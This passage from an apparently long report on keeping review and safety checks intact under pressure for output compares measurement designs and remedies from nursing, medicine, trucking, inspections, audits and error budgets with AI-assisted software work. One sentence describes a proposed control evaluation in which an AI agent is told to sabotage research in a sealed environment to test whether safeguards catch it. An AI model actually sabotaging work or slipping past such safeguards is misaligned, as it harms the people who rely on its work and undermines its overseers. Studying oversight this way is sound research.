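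### Threats to the measurements

Self-selection is the most familiar threat to such a study, because teams that choose to adopt AI may already differ from those that don't. Random assignment solves this only if teams stay in their groups. Researchers should therefore analyze every team as part of its assigned group, even if a team in the no-AI group used AI anyway, and report how often that happened.

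AI models also improve during a study. When He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of three model releases, they included a fake release in August 2025 as a check. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the method was picking up a general rise in use. Logging the model version for each change helps, but observing comparison teams in the same months helps more. Reporting the effect of the tools available in a given period is also more honest than reporting the effect of "AI."

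A measure can also stop working once people have a reason to improve it. If a company rewards comments, reviewers will write more of them. A company may instead treat time spent checking as something to reduce. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which AI-suggested fixes made reviews take 5.5 percent longer, because reviewers felt responsible for vetting the fixes too. The longer review time counted as a harm in the trial. After the company hid the suggestions from reviewers by default, a second trial found no increase in review time. Hiding them may be sensible if code authors check the fixes themselves, but a company that tests every tool this way will tend to remove whatever makes reviews take longer.

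Some harms appear only after the study ends. By July, a code change released in January has had more time to cause problems than one released in June, so researchers should compare changes over equal periods, such as the first six months after release. To catch security flaws, they should keep a random sample of the code and examine it again a year or two later.

Growing volume also dilutes revert rates, especially if most of the extra changes are simple. Researchers should therefore report both the number and the share of changes reverted at each level of risk, and look equally hard for errors in both groups.

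### Seeding errors safely

Seeding errors is risky because one could reach users. Somebody outside the review process should keep a register of every seeded error, and software should block any change containing one from going live, even if everyone approves it. Researchers should remove the error and tell the reviewer as soon as the review ends, before anyone builds on it. Hospitals should use archived cases in a separate list and never alter the record of a patient who is waiting for a result.

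Reviewers should know about the study and agree to it, but they shouldn't know which changes contain seeded errors. Knowing about the study may make them more alert, so both groups need the same information. Managers should see only team results and shouldn't use them for pay or discipline. Otherwise, reviewers would have a reason to hunt for seeded errors and neglect everything else. Staff should be able to stop the study if it puts too much strain on them.

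Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones, because detection rates can depend on the type of error. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89 percent of the errors that left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44 to 67 percent of the other kinds. An organization's own past incidents are probably the best source of realistic errors. Seeded errors should be rare, because people tend to miss more of what they seldom see, so frequent seeding could make reviewers look better than they normally are.

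Seeding errors in ordinary work is better than seeding them in a separate test. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs until the researchers required at least one. People may try harder with code they will have to maintain. Chan and colleagues propose a related test for AI developers, in which an AI agent is told to sabotage research inside a sealed copy of the normal work environment. The share of its actions that the company's safeguards catch would measure what oversight can do, but not quite what it achieves in daily work.

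### What to record before the rollout

An organization that isn't ready to run a trial can still keep records that make a later study possible. Six months before the rollout is a reasonable minimum. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a difference-in-differences study of Java projects, used six months on each side of the month of adoption. The record should include:

- for each change, its date, size, team and level of risk, whether AI wrote it, and which model;
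- for each human review, the time spent, the comments and the decision;
- for each automated review, the tool and version, what it found, and what the author did about it;
- for each error found after release, its severity, when someone found it, which change caused it, and which reviews that change had passed;
- for each team and month, hours worked, the number of reviewers, any output target, and any change to the review rules;
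- managers' written limits on incidents, and their rules for which changes may skip human review;
- a random sample of finished changes for auditors to examine later.

Ordinary software logs already contain most of the data on changes and reviews. Time spent reading usually needs extra tracking, and managers should not be able to see it for individuals. The organization should also record the date each team gets the tool and, if it can, randomize the order, because it can't do so once every team has access.

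## Countermeasures that have been tested in other fields

Hospitals, factories and transport regulators were trying to protect safety from pressure for output long before AI. Their experience suggests three tests for a rule meant to do this. It has to make people do something they would not have done anyway. It has to leave them no easy way to shift the pressure to something nobody measures. And somebody has to accept the lost output when the rule stops work, or the rule is unlikely to last.

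### Minimum nurse staffing

Nurses do much of a hospital's checking because they are usually the first to see a patient getting worse. A hospital that needs to save money can give each nurse more patients, which may have no visible effect for a while. A minimum staffing rule prevents this by limiting how many patients each nurse can have.

California passed a law in 1999 that set a separate minimum level of nurse staffing for each type of hospital unit. Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, compared hospitals whose general wards had been below the minimum with hospitals that already met it. The law forced the first group to add nursing time, which rose by 58 minutes per patient per day relative to the second group, or by 36 minutes without an adjustment for how ill the patients were. The wage bill for a day of care rose by 9 percent.

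Hospitals also saved money where the law allowed it. They relied more on younger nurses and on nurses with a lower license, and they cut about 16 of an average 118 beds. Spare beds are also a safety margin, as Cook and Rasmussen's case of the full hospital showed, though the remaining beds in California were still only about 64 percent full.

Studies disagree on whether patients benefited. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) found no evidence that patients became safer at the hospitals the law forced to change. Raja followed hospitals for longer and found that heart attack patients went home 5 percent sooner, with no increase in readmissions and no change in deaths. The reduction in length of stay grew from 2.6 percent in the first year, which could have been chance, to 6.9 percent after three years. That would fit new nurses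 getting better at the job, and might explain why studies that stopped earlier found little.

Results from Queensland, Australia, are more encouraging. In July 2016 the state required 27 public hospitals to average at least one nurse for every four patients on general adult wards by day, and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that the rule did not cover. Two years later, the odds that a patient would die within 30 days had fallen by 11 percent at the hospitals with ratios and had not changed significantly at the others. Stays also shortened more at the hospitals with ratios. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the additional nurses. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021),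 a set of slides about the study, estimated that the ratios had prevented 145 deaths.

The government chose the hospitals, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed to the result. The staffing figures come from surveys that only about three in ten nurses answered, and they were reliable for just 36 of the 55 hospitals. Still, deaths fell most where staffing improved most, and one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent lower odds of death.

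A legal minimum doesn't guarantee compliance. In 2018 California raised the minimum for nursing homes to 3.5 hours of care per resident per day, including 2.4 hours from nurse aides. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) found that total staffing rose by 4.8 percent compared with neighboring states. But only about 90 percent of homes met the total requirement, and about 70 percent met the requirement for aides.

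The closest counterpart in software would be a daily limit on how many lines of changed code one reviewer may handle. For AI agents, it could be a limit on how many one person supervises. California's experience suggests that companies would respond partly by giving the work to junior reviewers, so the rule should specify who counts as a reviewer. The benefit may also take a few years to appear, which is a long time in a field where the tools change every few months.

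### Shift limits for trainee doctors

Many trainee doctors in the United States work shifts of 24 hours or more. In 2011, the body that accredits their training limited first-year trainees to 16-hour shifts to reduce mistakes caused by fatigue. It dropped that limit in 2017.

Two large trials tested whether limiting trainee doctors' shift lengths and requiring time off between shifts helps patients. FIRST randomly assigned 117 surgical training programs to the standard rules or to flexible ones that waived these requirements. Flexible rules did not lead to more deaths or serious complications. iCOMPARE made a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programs. The share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6 to 12.5 percent under flexible rules and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent under standard ones.

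Under iCOMPARE's preset standard, flexible rules counted as no worse if they raised mortality by less than one percentage point. The result met that standard, with an upper limit of 0.93 points. But one point is one additional death per 100 patients, so the trial ruled out only a fairly large harm. It also failed to show that flexible rules were no worse for 30-day readmissions or long hospital stays.

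A third trial suggests why shorter shifts may do less good than expected. Six pediatric intensive care units each spent eight months with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months with shifts of at most 16. Trainees slept almost four hours more per week on the shorter shifts but made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79 on the long shifts. The number of patients per trainee had risen from 6.7 to 8.8 because the units had not added enough doctors to cover the new schedule. After the researchers adjusted for patients per trainee, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors.

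The adjustment came from a secondary analysis. Of the six units, one had fewer errors with short shifts, two had about the same number and three had more. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had found 36 percent more serious errors on long shifts. The systematic review *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* found mixed evidence even on tiredness. Some randomized trials found that trainees on shorter shifts were less sleepy or more attentive, and others found no difference.

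An employer that limits code review to four hours a day to keep reviewers alert could make the same mistake. If the number of changes stays the same, reviewers will be fresher but have less time for each one. The employer would also need to limit the number of changes each reviewer handles or pay for more reviewers.

### Electronic logs for truck drivers

US truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. They used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On December 18, 2017, the Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all semi-trucks to carry a device that logs driving time electronically. It had forecast that this would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

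Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller checked the forecast against four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years before, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a comparison group for smaller carriers.

Drivers obeyed the limit on hours much more often after the mandate. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the worst violations fell by about 36 percent soon after the mandate, and by more than half once strict enforcement began in April 2018. At companies with a single truck, hours violations fell by 43 percent, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following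 too closely, rose by 26 percent at the same companies.

The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reported that crashes, which had been forecast to fall, rose 11.6 percent for independent owner-operators and 9 percent for carriers with two to 20 trucks.

The likely reason is that drivers are paid by the mile, which rewards them for covering as much distance as they can, according to the trade publication FreightWaves. For example, a driver might have covered 660 miles in 12 hours, at an average of 55 miles an hour, and logged only 11 hours. An electronic log holds the same driver to 11 hours, so they have to average 60 miles an hour to earn the same amount. The device limits hours but doesn't change the pressure to exceed them. Research also links fatal truck crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so drivers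 may have stopped breaking the hours limit only to commit a deadlier offense.

An industry analyst disagrees with this account in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*. The analyst compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after and reported a dramatic fall in speeding violations across the industry. Many carriers buy the logging devices together with systems that report a truck's speed to its managers, and the analyst credited those systems for the fall. However, the devices were already mandatory for more than three of the eight "before" months, and the analyst did not dispute the finding on crashes.

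The crash totals are also inconclusive. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD mandate actually increases accidents unsafe driving behavior says report* gives an average of 1,717 truck crashes a week before the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 in the first months of full enforcement. Light enforcement ran from December to March, when winter weather makes roads worse. Earlier research had found fewer crashes at carriers that used more ELDs, but those carriers had chosen to install them and may have been more careful anyway.

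The finding on hours is therefore solid, but the finding on speeding is contested, and none of this evidence shows a clear fall in crashes. A small benefit could still have gone undetected in less than two years.

A company would repeat the mistake if it began to log review minutes while still rewarding people for merged changes. Reviewers could leave a change open on the screen while they did something else, and programmers could put more code into each change, so that 30 minutes of review covered twice as much. The logs would show compliance even if the code got less scrutiny. The company would do better to stop rewarding merged changes first, just as a trucking company could pay its drivers by the hour, and only then decide what it needs to monitor.

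### Surprise inspections

Workload limits give people time to check but can't ensure that they use it well, so somebody also has to inspect the results. Regulators have found it useful to inspect at random, because a workplace that might be inspected at any time has a reason to stay safe all year.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in high-injury industries in California with 409 similar ones that were not. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The inspections had no detectable effect on sales, employment or the firm's survival.

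The inspections were random, but the study was not quite a randomized trial because the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been eligible for the random draw but not selected. They had to find their own comparison group, so the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate in a review with the same title as the paper.

The same three researchers later studied a federal program in which they did know who had been in the lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarizes the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces that the lottery selected had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Again there was no sign of harm to the business. The first study's estimate was probably too optimistic for a typical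 inspection, though the two studies also covered different workplaces and counted injuries differently.

Even a small effect may be worth paying for. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, or $4,250 per injury prevented. That figure excludes what employers spent fixing hazards.

An AI company could adopt the method with little effort by having a second person re-review a random sample of finished changes. The sample should include changes that only software had reviewed. But inspections work only if inspectors can recognize hazards, and a subtle flaw in 3,000 lines of code is harder to recognize than an unguarded saw.

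### Auditors who don't depend on the company

An inspection also loses its value if the inspector has a reason to find no problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit an annual audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably inventing their figures.

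Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency then repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

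Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as meeting the standard. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the change did not come from hiring better people. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

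The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that some ordinary safeguards were not enough. Gujarat already made plants change auditors after three years and threatened to disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. It also limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, which gave auditors time to do the work, but they still had a reason not to do it.

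If an AI developer picks and pays its own outside auditor under the White House Accord, the arrangement would be roughly the one that failed in Gujarat. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests.

Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder than randomly assigning auditors to factories. Only a handful of frontier developers exist and few evaluators have the skills to test their models, so there would be few possible pairings. An evaluator who changes developers often may also never learn how any of their systems work. And two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas the soot in a factory chimney can be measured. Random assignment would be simpler within a single company, where software could pick reviewers at random from those who know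 the code, so that programmers can't keep choosing the colleague who approves everything.

### Error budgets

Google's reliability engineers popularized the error budget, which limits how much a service may fail in a given period. A service with a target of working 99.9 percent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Programmers may release changes as often as they like until those minutes are used up, after which they may release only urgent repairs until the service is back within its limit.

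This gives the people who want faster releases a reason to care about checking. Suppose the team in the 40-change example gets a budget of 21 escaped errors per quarter, the number it had before AI. If it doubles its output and lets 4.8 errors escape each week, it will use up the budget in the fifth week and have no normal releases for two months. A team that expects this will probably slow down earlier.

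The budget counts only failures that somebody notices, so a security flaw that stays hidden for two years uses up none of it. A manager who wants to keep releasing can also argue that an incident was too minor to count. A catastrophic failure may use up no more of the budget than a long, harmless outage, unless the company weights errors by severity.

An error budget also builds in risk compensation, because a team that has not used up its allowed failures may release more. If a better checker reduces failures, the company has to lower the budget to keep any of that reduction.

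The evidence is only descriptive. Companies have published their policies and engineers have described good experiences with them, but nobody appears to have compared similar teams with and without a budget. A company with many teams could run that trial fairly easily.

### Authority to stop the line

Toyota became famous for letting any worker on its assembly lines stop production. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line stops. The purpose is to catch defects before they move down the line, where they would be more expensive to repair. Many oil, construction and chemical companies give their workers a similar right to stop unsafe work.

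The evidence for this is also descriptive. Toyota did many other things at the same time, so its success doesn't show how much the cord contributed. It is also easy to give people the right to stop the line, but anyone with an output target, like the team leaders in Repenning and Sterman's study, will find that right hard to use.

A software team could let any reviewer block a release, and an AI developer could let any employee pause a training run until someone independent had looked at it. Managers should then publish how often people use this power. If output has doubled and nobody has stopped anything for a year, the work may be going extremely well, or staff may believe that stopping it would hurt their careers. Blocking a software change disrupts less work than stopping an assembly line, because everyone else can carry on.

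### Taxes and caps

To counter the rebound effect, economists propose keeping the activity from getting cheaper. If a new car needs 20 percent less fuel per mile, a tax that raises the price of fuel by 25 percent leaves the cost per mile unchanged. The driver has no new reason to drive farther, so the full fuel saving remains. Sorrell's review recommended energy or carbon pricing for this reason.

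Drivers who can't afford a new car pay more under such a tax, which is one reason it is unpopular. If the government returns the revenue, people may spend some of it on other things that use energy. The tax also has to keep rising as efficiency and incomes grow.

A cap limits total use directly. If a country allows its industry to burn 100 million tons of coal a year, better furnaces can't raise the total above that. They also can't lower it as long as the cap is the only thing holding use down, because other factories can burn the coal that one factory saves. As with an error budget, an efficiency gain then reduces the total only if the government lowers the cap.

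For a software team, the tax could be extra review time. AI cuts the work per change from 2.5 hours to 1.5. If the company then requires one more hour of review per change, checking takes up all the saved time, and a team with 100 hours a week can make no more changes than before. The table compares this rule with others, using the invented catch rates from the original example.

| Rule | Changes per week | Review per change | Escaped errors per week |
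|---|---|---|---|
| None, team doubles its output | 80 | 15 min | 4.8 |
| At least 30 minutes of review per change | 67 | 30 min | 2.7 |
| At most 40 changes a week | 40 | 15–90 min | 0.4–2.4 |
| At most 1.6 escaped errors a week | 54 | 51 min | 1.6 |
| One additional hour of review per change | 40 | 90 min | 0.4 |

The row for 1.6 errors is based on the assumption that the catch rate rises evenly between 30 and 90 minutes of review. The rule of not letting more errors escape than before AI still allows the team to produce 35 percent more, which many customers would welcome. It is also the hardest rule to enforce, because nobody knows at the time how many errors have escaped.

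A limit on volume is easy to enforce, but like a common limit on the speed of AI research, it doesn't ensure care. The team could skim the work and go home early instead of spending its 40 spare hours on review.

A sensible rule would require more review for riskier changes, because an hour of compulsory review would be wasted on a corrected spelling mistake. But this gives programmers a reason to describe their changes as low-risk, so someone other than the programmer who made the change should decide the risk level, and a random sample of those decisions should be checked.

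### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | When it binds | Where the pressure can move | Who pays when output stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse ratios | Where staffing was below the minimum | Junior staff, fewer spare beds | The hospital, and patients waiting for a bed |
| Shift limits | Where shifts were longer | More patients per doctor | The hospital, if it hires cover |
| Electronic logs | Where drivers had exceeded their hours | Speed | Drivers with pay by the mile |
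| Random inspections | If inspectors can see the hazard | Hazards that are hard to see | The employer |
| Independent audits | If the regulator acts on them | Harms the audit does not measure | The plant |
| Error budgets | If managers enforce the halt | Hidden or reclassified failures | The product team and its customers |
| Authority to stop work | If workers dare to use it | Silence about problems | The company, and sometimes the worker |
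| Tax or cap | If it is strict enough | Activities it does not cover | Customers and producers |

The truck mandate did well on the first test and badly on the other two. It made drivers keep to their hour limits, but they could still speed, and they lost income if they didn't speed. Queensland's nurse ratios look stronger on the last test. The public health system paid for the additional nurses and got the savings from shorter stays, so it had a reason to keep the rule.

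Few AI users are in Queensland's position. A software company pays for every hour of review, while its customers bear much of the harm from errors, so the company may drop a voluntary rule as soon as it becomes expensive. Making the company pay for that harm, through contracts or liability law, would bring its position closer to Queensland's.

The three remedies also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Reserved review time lets people check work properly, random re-review shows whether they did, and an error budget limits the damage if they didn't. Using all three would take more resources than using one, and nobody has tested the combination in AI-assisted work.

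### Rules for AI-assisted work so far

Some organizations have begun to adopt such rules, mostly without measuring the results. Some developers in Newman and colleagues' survey had seen a company block oversized pull requests. This limit stops programmers from hiding more work in each change, but they can still split a large change into ten small ones, so it needs to be paired with a limit on total volume. Others had set aside more time for review, but without a rule to protect that time, a manager with a deadline can easily take it back.

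Debian and OWASP guidelines call for a person to review every change, but a reviewer can comply by approving a change after a glance. The main drawback is delay. At the company that set out to double its output, the slowest of the closely reviewed changes took even longer to merge. StrongDM avoids that wait by forbidding human review, so it depends on its automated checks being good enough.

Research funders have a similar problem with volume. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would accept no more than six grant applications a year from any one lead researcher. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI tools had helped to write some of the large batches. The limit protects reviewers' time, is easy to enforce, and affects few researchers, since most never submit that many. However, a laboratory could get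 around it by submitting extra applications under a colleague's name, and the limit excludes good applications as well as bad ones.

Regulators have been loosening limits on the pace of physical inspection, with higher limits for AI-assisted Pap tests and a proposal for faster poultry lines. For poultry, they cite the economic benefit that plants forgo at present speeds.

Frontier developers have tried stopping rules and found them hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to act on it. When OpenAI restricted Astra, other models soon used most of the freed computing power, so a rule meant to slow a developer down would have to cover all of its models together.
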